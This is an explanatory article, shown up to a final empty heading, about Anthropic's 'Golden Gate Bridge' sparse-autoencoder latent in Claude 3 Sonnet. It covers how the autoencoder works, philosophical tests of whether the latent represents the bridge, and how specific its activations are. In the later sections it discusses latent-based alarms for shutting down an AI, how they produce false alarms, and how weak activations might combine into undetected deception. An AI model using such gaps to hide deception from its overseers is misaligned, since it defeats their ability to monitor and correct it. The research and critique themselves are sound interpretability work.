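# The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet: what was found and what it shows

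## The latent and the dictionary it comes from

The Golden Gate Bridge latent is one unit of a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained to break the internal activity of their language model Claude 3 Sonnet into simpler parts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported that the latent's strongest responses are essentially all to mentions of the bridge. The latent responds to mentions in several languages and to photographs, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers set the latent to ten times its highest observed value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic published the paper on its research site on 21 May 2024 and posted it to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026.

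Given these results, Sonnet may use this latent's direction to represent the bridge, or the direction may only correlate with discussion of the bridge. Deciding between these readings requires knowing what the autoencoder does and what its training could have found.

### The residual stream and the trouble with neurons

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, which a stack of layers revises in turn. Each layer takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it, so the vector halfway up the stack is the sum of everything the earlier layers have contributed. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. *Talking Heads* found that, in two language models, some layers write information into a narrow part of the stream and later layers read it out. If Sonnet's early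 layers detect that a passage is about the bridge and its later layers use that information, the information has to reach them through the residual stream.

The Golden Gate Bridge concept would probably be hard to find in individual neurons, the units inside each layer, because neurons have a reputation for being hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Sonnet's neurons did not closely match the autoencoder's units either. Templeton and colleagues compared a random subset of units from their smallest autoencoder with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of these units, the most correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

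Two works from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, now dispute the premise that neurons are unreadable. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative responses, counted separately) have one main job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, wrote short descriptions of neurons in a related model and used them to predict, with 95% accuracy against random text, whether a neuron would fire on a passage. They grant that some neurons do mix unrelated jobs. Neither work covers Sonnet, whose weights are private, so whether it had a bridge neuron remains an open question. If the two works are right, an autoencoder is less necessary than it seemed in 2024, but the observations about the bridge latent would still hold.

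Templeton and colleagues started from two hypotheses about how networks represent concepts. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activity, and the more strongly the concept is present, the further the activity vector extends in that direction. The superposition hypothesis adds that these directions need not be exactly perpendicular. A thousand-dimensional space has room for only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones, so a network could use these to represent more concepts than its vectors have entries. This causes interference, because activity along one direction also registers weakly along others.

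Neither hypothesis is firmly established. Templeton and colleagues found them useful but not well tested, and thought it quite plausible that some concepts occupy higher-dimensional shapes instead of lines. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry* goes further and treats it as known that not every concept is represented as a straight line.

Templeton and colleagues use "feature" both for the concepts that a network supposedly represents and for the units of their autoencoder. Using one word for both makes sense if the units are the concepts, but whether that is true of the bridge unit is the question at issue. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) keeps "feature" for a concept the model actually operates on and uses "latent" for a learned direction that may encode one. By these definitions the bridge unit is a latent, whether or not it encodes a feature.

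### How the autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the residual-stream vector x at one token, represents it as a short list of active latents, and rebuilds the vector from that list. People also call it a dictionary because its latents are a fixed set of directions from which it rebuilds every vector. Templeton and colleagues rescaled the vectors before applying the SAE, so that their average squared length equals the number of dimensions.

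The encoder works out how active each latent is. Latent i has an encoder direction eᵢ and a constant bᵢ:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The dot product eᵢ · x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when x has a large component in the direction of eᵢ. ReLU turns any negative result into zero. The constant bᵢ therefore sets a threshold. If bᵢ = −2, for example, the latent is zero unless the dot product is greater than 2.

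The decoder then adds up one vector for each active latent, in proportion to its activity:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, b is a constant vector, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all of these numbers together so as to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over a great many tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second, an L1 penalty, grows with the latents' activations, which pushes most latents to zero on most tokens. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, and Templeton and colleagues chose 5. In the penalty, they multiplied each activation by the length of its decoder vector, ‖dᵢ‖, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the activations tiny and the decoder vectors correspondingly long, with no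 change to the reconstruction. They report the product fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖ as a latent's activation.

The penalty also makes activations too small, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose one latent alone should account for a vector, and that latent has a decoder vector of length 1 and a true strength of s. If its activation is a, the loss is (s − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = s − λ/2 rather than at s. Templeton and colleagues believed that shrinkage significantly harmed their autoencoders. Because of shrinkage, the highest observed activation, which is the unit of measurement in the steering experiments, is probably an underestimate.

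The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few parts, and has no term for bridges, concepts, or what Sonnet goes on to write. The researchers attached the description "Golden Gate Bridge" afterwards, by looking at what made the latent active. They acknowledged that the loss is a proxy for the interpretable units they wanted, and that they had no ground truth to check it against.

### Why a latent has two directions

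Each latent has an encoder direction and a decoder direction. The training recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) starts each encoder direction as a copy of its decoder direction, then lets the two diverge during training.

A tiny example, with invented numbers, shows why they would. Suppose that the residual stream had only two dimensions and the dictionary only two latents: one for the bridge, with decoder direction (1, 0), and one for San Francisco, with decoder direction (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and they overlap, as one might expect of related topics. Leave the constants at zero. Now take a token about San Francisco with no bridge in sight:

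x = 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)

If the bridge latent also used its decoder direction, (1, 0), as its encoder direction, it would wrongly compute an activation of 3. The San Francisco latent would correctly compute 5 using its own decoder direction. The decoder would then build 3 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 4), for a squared error of 9, and the penalty would apply to a total activity of 8 when 5 would be enough.

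An encoder direction of (1, −0.75) does better. On the San Francisco token it gives 3 − 3 = 0, so the bridge latent does not activate. On a pure bridge token, (5, 0), it gives 5. On a token that mixes the two at full strength, (8, 4), it gives 8 − 3 = 5, which is also correct. (The San Francisco latent needs its own correction, to (0, 1.25).) Adding a constant of −3 instead would also have removed the false activation, but it would have lowered the pure bridge token's score from 5 to 2.

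The latent contributes its decoder direction to the reconstruction. Its encoder direction is the one that best separates that contribution from everything else in the dictionary. In the example, the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

The gap can be wider in real autoencoders than in the example. A replication of *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which trained an autoencoder on a one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5. The discussion around *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* cites this figure and offers two explanations: the benign kind of correction in the example, and absorption, in which a general latent does not activate on tokens where a more specific latent represents its content instead. Computing the similarity for the bridge latent would require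 its weights, which Anthropic has not published.

Different experiments test different directions. The bridge latent's encoder direction and constant determine which sentences and photographs activate it. Its decoder direction determines which other latents lie near it and what happens when someone steers with it. The latent could activate on almost nothing but the bridge and still have a decoder vector that represents a good deal else.

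### The 34-million-latent dictionary

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Sonnet, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. The bridge latent is labeled 34M/31164353 because it is number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary. They trained all three on the residual stream at the middle layer, partly because it takes less compute to work with than the insides of the layers, and partly because they expected abstract concepts to appear about halfway through the model.

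The model was the finetuned Claude 3 Sonnet then in public use, which Anthropic had released on 4 March 2024. The dictionary's training data resembled parts of the text from Sonnet's first, general phase of training. It contained no images and no transcripts in the "Human" and "Assistant" format of Sonnet's conversations, so the dictionary had not been trained on the kinds of photographs and chats used in the later experiments.

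About 65% of the 33.5 million latents were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million live ones. On an average token, fewer than 300 latents were active, or about one in forty thousand of the live ones. The reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activity. The dictionary therefore leaves up to 35% of the variance unexplained, and that part could include some of Sonnet's information about the bridge.

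The dictionary also lacks latents for many things that Sonnet knows. Sonnet could list all of the London boroughs when asked, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept has its own latent depends largely on how often it comes up in text. In each of the three dictionaries, a concept became more likely than not to have its own latent at a frequency slightly below one over the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens, and a landmark as famous as the Golden Gate Bridge should come up far more often. The fact that the bridge has its own latent therefore reflects how much people write about it and how large a dictionary Anthropic trained, as well as something about Sonnet. A missing latent is weak evidence that Sonnet doesn't represent a concept, since several latents can represent it jointly. Templeton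 and colleagues point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City.

The autoencoder's design also affects which latents the dictionary contains. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that every type of SAE has a built-in assumption about how a model arranges its concepts, and may miss concepts arranged differently. The assumption in ReLU SAEs, including the one used here, is that a flat boundary can separate the vectors that contain a concept from those that don't. The bridge concept may well fit this assumption, but the SAE would have produced directions even if Sonnet's concepts did not fit it.

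Anthropic has changed its method since it trained the dictionary that contains the bridge latent. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) replaces ReLU with a function that stays at zero up to a learned threshold and then passes the full value. It also replaces the L1 penalty with one that levels off at high activations, and adds a small penalty on inactive latents that greatly reduces the number of dead ones.

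### What outsiders can check

Anthropic has not released the weights of Sonnet or the dictionary, and it has not disclosed the model's size. Besides the paper, it published browsable pages that show text samples for individual latents at different levels of activity. The samples come from The Pile and Common Crawl, two public text collections, and not from Anthropic's internal training data. Templeton and colleagues picked the example images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. Readers can use the text samples to judge whether "Golden Gate Bridge" describes them fairly, but nobody outside the company can test the latent on a new sentence, measure the angle between its two directions, or repeat the steering.

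Anthropic has also retired Sonnet itself. Its *Model deprecations* page gives the date as 21 July 2025, and requests to retired models now fail on the platforms Anthropic operates. Amazon Bedrock and Google's service set their own schedules. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its past models and hopes to make the models publicly available again at some point. It has kept Claude Opus 3, a larger model of the same generation, available to paying subscribers after retirement, but has not promised to do this for every model. Sonnet's retirement limits research on the bridge latent less than it might seem to, because ordinary access returned only text, never the residual stream. It does rule out simple comparisons, such as giving a steering prompt to the unaltered model.

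Outsiders can still train dictionaries of the same kind on models with public weights, and much of the later evidence about SAEs comes from such work. Although those results are relevant to the method in general, the only evidence about latent 34M/31164353 itself is what Anthropic chose to publish.

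## What separates representing a concept from being associated with it

For each latent they examined closely, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tried to show that the concept is reliably present in the context when the latent is active, and that changing the latent's activity produces relevant behavior. A latent could pass both tests without representing the bridge. Anthropic's *golden gate claude*, the announcement of a public demonstration of the steered model, went further and called what the researchers had found "the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge". *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats that further claim as a hypothesis.

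The size of this step depends on what "represent" means. Harding (2023) points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that machine learning researchers often call any internal state of a network a representation. In that sense the claim is trivially true. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more strictly, for a state that stands for something and, by doing so, helps explain what the system does.

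### Four notions

Correlation is the weakest relation the latent could have to the bridge. Two things correlate, or carry information about each other, when knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The usual measure is mutual information:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 passages are about San Francisco, that 20 of these mention the bridge, and that no other passage does. A latent that is active on exactly the 100 San Francisco passages is not specific to the bridge. Yet learning whether it is active removes about 65% of the uncertainty about whether a passage mentions the bridge (from 0.0208 bits to 0.0072). *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that tree rings likewise carry information about a tree's age,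 with no cognitive system involved.

A latent detects the bridge if it is active when the input concerns the bridge and inactive otherwise, so it needs both high sensitivity and high specificity. The San Francisco latent in the example has perfect sensitivity to the bridge but a specificity of only 20%. Even a perfect detector might have no effect if no later layer of Sonnet responded to it.

Representing the bridge requires that Sonnet use the latent's information as information about the bridge, and that this information can be wrong.

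Having a concept of the bridge is more demanding still. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint, which says that anyone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G, for every property G of which they have a conception. So someone who can think that the bridge is long, and who knows what it is for something to be closed, must be able to think that the bridge is closed. Philosophers disagree about how strict the constraint should be, and *The Generality of Particular Thought* argues for a weaker version. A single latent could not meet any version, because it has only one number per token, which can't distinguish "the bridge is open" from "the bridge is closed". If there is a concept here, it belongs to Sonnet as a whole, and the latent is at most part of the mechanism behind it. Sonnet could also have the concept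 even if this latent were only a correlate.

### Harding's conditions and how to test them

Harding considers a system performing a task, the internal activity that each input produces partway through, and some property of the inputs. The activity represents the property if it meets three conditions:

- Information: the activity carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
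- Misrepresentation: the activity can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

Harding regards these as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions, and accepts that representation will come in degrees.

Researchers can test each condition. To test for information, they train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the property from the activity, and check it on new inputs. To test for use, they alter the activity so that probes predict the property with less confidence, while predictions of other properties stay nearly the same. If the output gets worse, the system was using the information. To test for misrepresentation, they shift the activity toward the property's true value, still holding other properties steady, and see whether the output improves.

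Harding illustrates the last test with an imagined error in which the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that BERT has treated "waltzes" as a verb. If so, pushing BERT's activity toward "noun" should raise the probability it gives to the sentence being grammatical.

The hard part for the bridge would be holding other properties steady, because text about the bridge is often also about San Francisco. Harding allows that when two properties are too closely correlated to control separately, there may be no fact about which one the activity represents.

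*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) proposes a similar set of jointly sufficient conditions. A state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behavior related to the thing, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behavior. Yetman does not include the possibility of error. Yetman's example is a paper map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it. The map represents only the streets, because only the information about them helps people find their way. The bridge latent carries information about the bridge, San Francisco, tourism and California. By Yetman's conditions, what it represents depends on which of this information Sonnet's later layers use.

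### The argument from the 2024 results

The case for the ambitious description runs roughly as follows:

1. The latent is active when a text mentions the bridge.
2. It is also active on mentions in other languages and on photographs.
3. The latents nearest to it have related meanings.
4. Raising its activity makes Sonnet talk about the bridge.
5. Therefore, the latent represents the bridge.

The latent responds to mentions of the bridge, which shows that it carries information about the bridge. It also responds to mentions in other languages and to photographs, so it is unlikely to be merely responding to an English phrase. Its related neighbors are weaker evidence, since a general San Francisco direction would have much the same neighbors. Steering shows that later layers react to the decoder direction. Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion that the latent represents the bridge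 doesn't follow without further assumptions.

One difference is that when a latent represents a concept, the same content activates it through its encoder direction and is contributed by its decoder direction. A latent could instead be active only on the bridge while its decoder vector pushes Sonnet toward "a famous San Francisco landmark". A strong push might well make Sonnet talk about the Golden Gate Bridge anyway, since the bridge is such an obvious example of one.

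The argument also depends on Sonnet ordinarily relying on the direction. When someone asks how long the bridge is, the answer might depend on this latent or on other parts of Sonnet's activity. Research on grammar gives some reason to test this rather than assume it. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) searched six language models for latents that encode violations of grammatical rules. It used ablation to check whether candidate latents affected how the models handled ungrammatical sentences but not grammatical ones. Of the 13 grammatical phenomena, many met one of its three criteria but very few met all three. The result shows that a promising candidate can fail a test of its effects, but not that such latents are absent, because the candidates may have been the wrong ones or the information may be spread over several layers.

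Finally, to represent a concept, the latent has to be capable of error, which it would not be if its activity meant only whatever had caused it. Philosophers contrast natural meaning, as when smoke means fire, with the meaning of sentences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Colleen's spots mean that she has measles only if she does have it, but the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" keeps its meaning when it is false.

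### Beckmann and Queloz on the bridge latent

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) defend a version of this argument in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They hold that understanding consists in grasping connections, and they distinguish three levels. Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing, state-of-the-world understanding connects things into facts, and principled understanding brings many facts under a rule. They use the bridge latent as a leading example, offering it as evidence of conceptual understanding.

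Beckmann and Queloz start their argument from training, where the text describes the bridge in many ways and many languages. A model predicts the following text better if it treats these as descriptions of the same thing. It will learn to tell the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge only if the distinction improves its predictions. Beckmann and Queloz grant that being active when the bridge is present is not enough for a latent to represent it, because a latent for bridges or famous landmarks would also be active. They rule out these alternatives because the Golden Gate Bridge latent reaches its strongest activations only when the bridge is present.

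They then raise a skeptic's objection that we should expect any good text predictor to contain a specific correlate of the bridge, whether or not that correlate is *about* the bridge. A model that predicts text well has to compress it efficiently, and efficient compression produces internal variables that correlate with whatever generated the text.

Beckmann and Queloz answer the skeptic with functional role semantics, a family of views on which a state's meaning depends on what it does within a system. They take two further criteria from Yetman and from a 2026 work by Williams. The latent must play a causal role in the mechanisms behind the model's robust bridge-related behavior, and the model must exploit it in a way that explains successful performance. In their view, the steering experiment shows that the latent is "a causal lever that the system actively exploits".

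Beckmann and Queloz also consider the view that genuine concepts can be applied incorrectly, and note that the steered model misapplied "Golden Gate Bridge" when it described itself. Some philosophers require only that other people can judge an application wrong, while others require that the state have the function of representing something. On the second requirement, they follow Mollo and Millière, who argue that training gives internal states such functions by selecting them for their effects. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the latent resembles a human concept in several significant respects and that the model has a functional analogue of conceptual understanding. They acknowledge in a footnote that researchers still dispute whether SAEs find a model's real features.

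The step from steering to exploitation is the weakest part of this argument. Clamping the latent far above its normal range shows that the direction can control what Sonnet writes. But the criterion requires the latent to explain Sonnet's successful performance, and Sonnet is not performing a task successfully when it calls itself a bridge. Beckmann and Queloz describe a better kind of test, done on Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers changed its internal record of a single disc, it proposed moves that were legal only on the altered board. A comparable experiment on Sonnet would swap the bridge latent for a Brooklyn Bridge latent during a question about location and check whether the answer changed from San Francisco to New York.

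The argument from function has a similar gap. Training can select a direction for its effects only if the direction affects ordinary predictions. If Sonnet's ordinary predictions never depended on this direction, it has no function to fail at, and the false self-description is just the result of outside interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia's examples include microelectrodes that trigger someone's mental representation of a dog. Such causes should typically not affect what the representation means.

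Beckmann and Queloz also sketch how a model could combine its representation of the bridge with facts, which matters for the generality constraint. A layer that receives the bridge direction could add directions for "in San Francisco" and "designed by Joseph Strauss". A direction for the year 1900 might suppress the link to San Francisco, since the bridge did not exist then. This would be a real but limited form of combination. However, their example is an idealized illustration of how such layers work, not a measurement of Sonnet, and they know of no test of the idea about 1900.

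### Some hard cases

Lisbon has a red suspension bridge that looks a lot like the Golden Gate Bridge. If a photograph of it strongly activated the latent, the latent would have failed as a detector. By Harding's test, it would also have misrepresented the photograph if Sonnet placed the bridge in California and lowering the latent's activation corrected the answer. If Sonnet correctly named Lisbon while the latent stayed active, the activity would more likely reflect the resemblance.

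One of the text passages that Templeton and colleagues list among the latent's strongest examples is about another structure that people often compare to the Golden Gate Bridge because of its color. Responding to this passage is correct if the latent represents a mention of the bridge, but not if the latent represents the bridge as the subject of the passage.

The strait under the bridge is called the Golden Gate, so a sentence about the strait's tides can share the bridge's name and location without being about the bridge. A latent that represents the name or the area should be strongly active on that sentence, while one that represents the bridge should be at most weakly active, unless the rest of the passage refers to the bridge.

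Conversely, a text can describe the bridge without naming it. Beckmann and Queloz write that the latent activates reliably on phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", but "reliably" goes beyond the published evidence, because Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring sensitivity rigorously. If the latent stayed inactive on a more obscure description, it might be tracking the name, or Sonnet might have failed to identify the bridge. Asking Sonnet to name the bridge would help distinguish these explanations.

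### The disjunction problem

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the best-known version of the general problem in 1984. Suppose that a mental state means *dog* because dogs cause it. If a fox in poor light also causes it, we would want to call this a mistake. But on a simple causal theory, we could instead say that the state means *dog or fox*, which would make it correct. We could turn any apparent error into a correct response in the same way, by adding its cause to the content. This is called the disjunction problem because the enlarged content is a disjunction, an "or" statement.

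The bridge latent also activates, more weakly, on other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments. Suppose it activates weakly on a passage about Alcatraz, the former island prison in San Francisco Bay. This looks like a small error if the latent means *the Golden Gate Bridge*, but it is correct if the latent means *the bridge or something near it*.

The response could also be an association, rather than an error or a sign of broader content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* considers someone who hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of a dog. The question caused the thought, but the person has made no mistake. A passage about Alcatraz might activate the bridge latent in the same way. Beckmann and Queloz take the strength of activation for an entity such as the bridge to reflect how much evidence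 the input gives for that entity, or how salient the input makes the entity for predicting the next token. Someone writing about Alcatraz is more likely than most writers to mention the bridge soon, so weak activation could be accurate. It could also be meaningless interference between overlapping directions.

Philosophers have tried several ways of separating the causes that fix a state's content from the rest. One is to count only causes that operate under normal conditions. This may exclude a fox in fog, but it doesn't exclude a clearly written passage on Alcatraz. Fodor's own solution was asymmetric dependence, which *meaning and mental representation 24* (2007), a blog's reading notes, explains with mice and shrews. Shrews can cause the mental symbol for a mouse only because mice do, whereas mice would cause it even if shrews did not. The latent has a superficially similar asymmetry,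 since a higher threshold could remove its response to Alcatraz while keeping its response to the bridge, and no threshold could do the reverse. But a San Francisco latent that happened to respond most strongly to the bridge would have the same asymmetry.

Other theories explain representation in terms of a state's function. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) emphasizes the function a state serves under normal conditions, and allows for functions that did not come from biological evolution. Applying this to Sonnet would mean finding out which effects of the direction improved the model's predictions during training. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that no solution to the problem is generally accepted.

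Experiments can still narrow the possibilities by testing how later layers respond to different levels of the latent's activity. If only strong activity makes Sonnet proceed as though the bridge were the topic, "Golden Gate Bridge" is a fair label for that part of the latent's range. If weak activity has just as much effect, the label is too narrow. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, objects that the label fits only the latent's very high activations.

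It is also unclear whether the latent could represent the bridge itself or only mentions and pictures of it. Yetman leaves open whether language models represent the wider world or merely features of text. Harding's conditions concern properties of inputs, so meeting them would show at most that the latent represents an input as being about the bridge. The published evidence could support the claim only in this modest sense.

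### What the two readings predict

The latent may be a concept representation, in this modest sense, or only an associated direction. The two readings lead to different expectations about most of the tests that researchers could run:

| Test | Concept representation | Associated direction |
|---|---|---|
| Weak activity | Has little effect, or tracks how likely the bridge is to come up | Shades gradually into related places and monuments, with similar effects throughout |
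| Names and descriptions | Active on clear descriptions without the name; at most weak on the strait | Follows the name, the area or the general topic |
| Languages and photographs | Active even without other San Francisco cues; mistakes about look-alikes lead to false answers | Depends on those cues, or responds to look-alikes that Sonnet identifies correctly |
| Nearest latents | Related in meaning | Related in meaning |
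| Moderate steering | Produces claims specific to the bridge that fit the question | Produces a drift toward San Francisco, bridges or tourism |
| Ablation | Harms answers about the bridge more than answers about Alcatraz | Changes little, or harms both about equally |

Finding related concepts among the latent's neighbors doesn't favor either reading, because both predict it. Ablation is the most direct test of whether Sonnet relies on the latent, but a null result would be hard to interpret. Harding notes that backup mechanisms elsewhere in a network can hide the effect of an intervention, so Sonnet might normally use the latent and still answer correctly without it.

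## How reliably the latent's activity indicates the bridge

An ablation experiment would be hard to interpret without knowing what normally activates the latent. In its public announcement, Anthropic described a combination of neurons that activates when Claude encounters a mention or a picture of the bridge. That leaves open how often the same combination is active when the bridge is absent, which is a matter of specificity:

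specificity = (activations on text about the bridge) / (all activations)

Statisticians usually call this quantity precision. They use "specificity" for the share of negative cases that a test correctly identifies as negative. Almost any latent would score close to 100% by that definition, because a latent is inactive on nearly every token.

### Scoring a thousand activations

In earlier work, the Anthropic team had studied latents for things like Arabic script and DNA sequences, which a simple rule can recognize from the characters. No such rule can decide whether a passage concerns the Golden Gate Bridge, so Templeton and colleagues used a language model as the judge. They drew roughly 1,000 activations of the latent from the dictionary's training data and asked Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet's larger sibling, to grade how well the description "Golden Gate Bridge" matched the text at each one. The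 rubric had four grades:

| Grade | Relation between the description and the text |
|---|---|
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the text that activated the latent |
| 2 | Only loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the context near it |
| 1 | Related to the context but not near the highlighted text, or only vaguely related |
| 0 | Completely irrelevant throughout the context, relative to ordinary internet text |

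The researchers then plotted how common each grade was at each level of activation. Opus rated the passages with strong activations as highly consistent with the description. The latent was less specific at weaker activations. Three other latents, for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, showed the same pattern.

Templeton and colleagues chose these four latents because they have straightforward descriptions, which makes automated grading more reliable. They did not present the four as typical. They also applied the rubric to randomly chosen latents and found them significantly more specific than neurons in the preceding layer. So the method also works on latents that were not hand-picked, although being more specific than neurons is a modest standard.

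### What the passages contain

Templeton and colleagues print five passages from the latent's top 20: a remark about a park next to the bridge, an account of guards protecting it, a traveler's plan to see it before sunset, some dialogue about a fort underneath it, and the passage already mentioned about a structure with similar coloring. All five contain the words "Golden Gate Bridge", so a latent that responded only to the name could have produced the same list. The examples therefore support high specificity but don't settle whether the latent responds to the name or to the bridge itself. The rubric wouldn't settle this either, because "Golden Gate Bridge" cleanly identifies the highlighted words in all five passages.

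The bridge latent activates more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges, and monuments and tourist attractions elsewhere. 1M/887839, a latent in the smallest dictionary, responds to a similar mix, including the Eiffel Tower, the Tower of Pisa, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. Unlike that latent, the bridge latent has essentially all of its strongest activations on the Golden Gate Bridge.

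### Why weak activations might be less specific

Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak end, which have quite different consequences for what the latent represents.

The strength of the activation might represent Sonnet's confidence that the bridge is present, which is close to Beckmann and Queloz's reading. If so, the share of passages that concern the bridge should rise with activation. It does, but most of the other explanations predict that too. A better test would compare different kinds of passage at the same activation level. If activation represents confidence, passages at that level should be about equally likely to concern the bridge whether they come from travel writing or engineering reports.

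Alternatively, the latent might respond most strongly to central examples and weakly to related ideas, such as the other landmarks. Its content would then be broader than its name, which raises the disjunction problem again.

Two further explanations treat the weak activations as noise. The noise could come from the SAE, whose architecture may be unable to separate concepts cleanly enough. If so, Sonnet's own representation of the bridge could be cleaner than the latent. The noise could instead be in Sonnet itself, as interference between overlapping directions. Later layers would then have to handle the same false signals that appear in the latent.

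Finally, the description may be slightly wrong in a way that shows up mainly at low activations. For example, the transit infrastructure latent responds strongly to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes, and weakly to assembly instructions that specify which through-holes to use for particular parts. Through-holes don't fit the label "transit infrastructure", but they do fit a more abstract one, such as "routes through or across things", which also covers the strong examples. A better label for the bridge latent is less obvious, though "famous landmarks, above all the Golden Gate Bridge" might cover its weak examples.

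These explanations could all be partly true, and the grades alone cannot separate them.

### Huben's objection to the name

Huben drew a harsher conclusion from the same chart in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, posted on 3 June 2024 in the newsletter *From AI to ZI*. The post compared naming the latent after the bridge to naming water "the drowning liquid". Huben accepted that the latent corresponds to the bridge at very high activations, but at the median activation the text is "irrelevant" to the bridge by Anthropic's own rubric. Reading the graph by eye, Huben estimated that fewer than 10% of activations fit the name.

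Huben also thinks the presentation of the results obscures this. Templeton and colleagues named the latent after its top examples, highlighted those examples, and steered at ten times the maximum activation rather than a tenth of it.

If Huben is reading the chart correctly and weak activations typically get a grade of 0, many of them have no visible connection to the bridge. Landmarks would not be typical of them either, since a passage about Alcatraz should earn at least a 1 for being vaguely related to the bridge. Noise, whether in the SAE or in Sonnet, would then better explain why the weak activations are less specific than a broad category of related places would.

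Reliability matters most to anyone who wants to use a latent as an alarm. Huben gives the example of a plan to shut an AI down whenever its "code error" latent is too active. If the latent is also active on many other things, the plan produces false alarms, and raising the threshold to avoid them means missing some real errors. Steering avoids this problem because the experimenter chooses the activation.

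### Do the small activations matter?

Templeton and colleagues expected very weak activations not to be especially meaningful, and argued that the largest ones have the most impact on the model's behavior. This is plausible because an activation of 0.6 adds a vector twelve times as long as an activation of 0.05 does. But the later layers are not linear, so they could respond to a small contribution and then hardly react to a larger one.

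"Scaling Monosemanticity" also reports that rounding small activations down to zero can improve specificity without substantially increasing the reconstruction error. The small increase is unsurprising. If the existing error has no component along the latent's direction, dropping an activation of size a adds a² to the squared error, so dropping 0.05 adds only 1/144 as much as dropping 0.6. A small increase in error therefore doesn't show that Sonnet doesn't use what the rounding removes.

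In August 2024, Anthropic reported comparisons between the standard SAE and several newer designs on a medium-sized model. The newer designs, which correct for shrinkage and in some cases also remove small activations, did better on tests of interpretability. This is some evidence that part of the unreliability of weak activations comes from how Anthropic trained the 2024 dictionary, although the comparison doesn't separate the effects of removing small activations and fixing shrinkage.

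In a comment on Huben's post, one of Huben's past co-authors proposed keeping the small activations but weighting every activation by its size. Specificity would then be the total activation on bridge text divided by the total activation on all text. The commenter reasoned that removing small activations harms a model's predictions, but less than removing large ones does.

The same commenter also said the small values could still matter to researchers tracing how later parts of a model compute with the results of earlier parts. Suppose a later latent adds together the bridge latent and a latent for positive sentiment. Someone who understands only the bridge latent's strong activations can explain the later latent when the bridge is the main topic, but not when a weak bridge activation combines with a little positive sentiment. Small values of several latents could even combine to produce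 deception or coding errors, with no single strong activation to reveal them.

As evidence against this worry, the commenter pointed to an experiment on the code-error latent. When Templeton and colleagues forced that latent to minus five times its maximum, Sonnet predicted error-free output for code that contained an error. This shows that the latent's direction considerably affects how Sonnet treats errors, but a value that extreme doesn't show what small activations ordinarily do.

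Huben responded by suggesting that researchers interpreting a latent could pretend it switches on only at about half its maximum. "Golden Gate Bridge" would probably be an accurate name for a latent defined this way. But the cutoff would exist only in the researchers' description, since Sonnet's residual stream would still contain the smaller values and its later layers could still use them.

### Counting activations and weighting them

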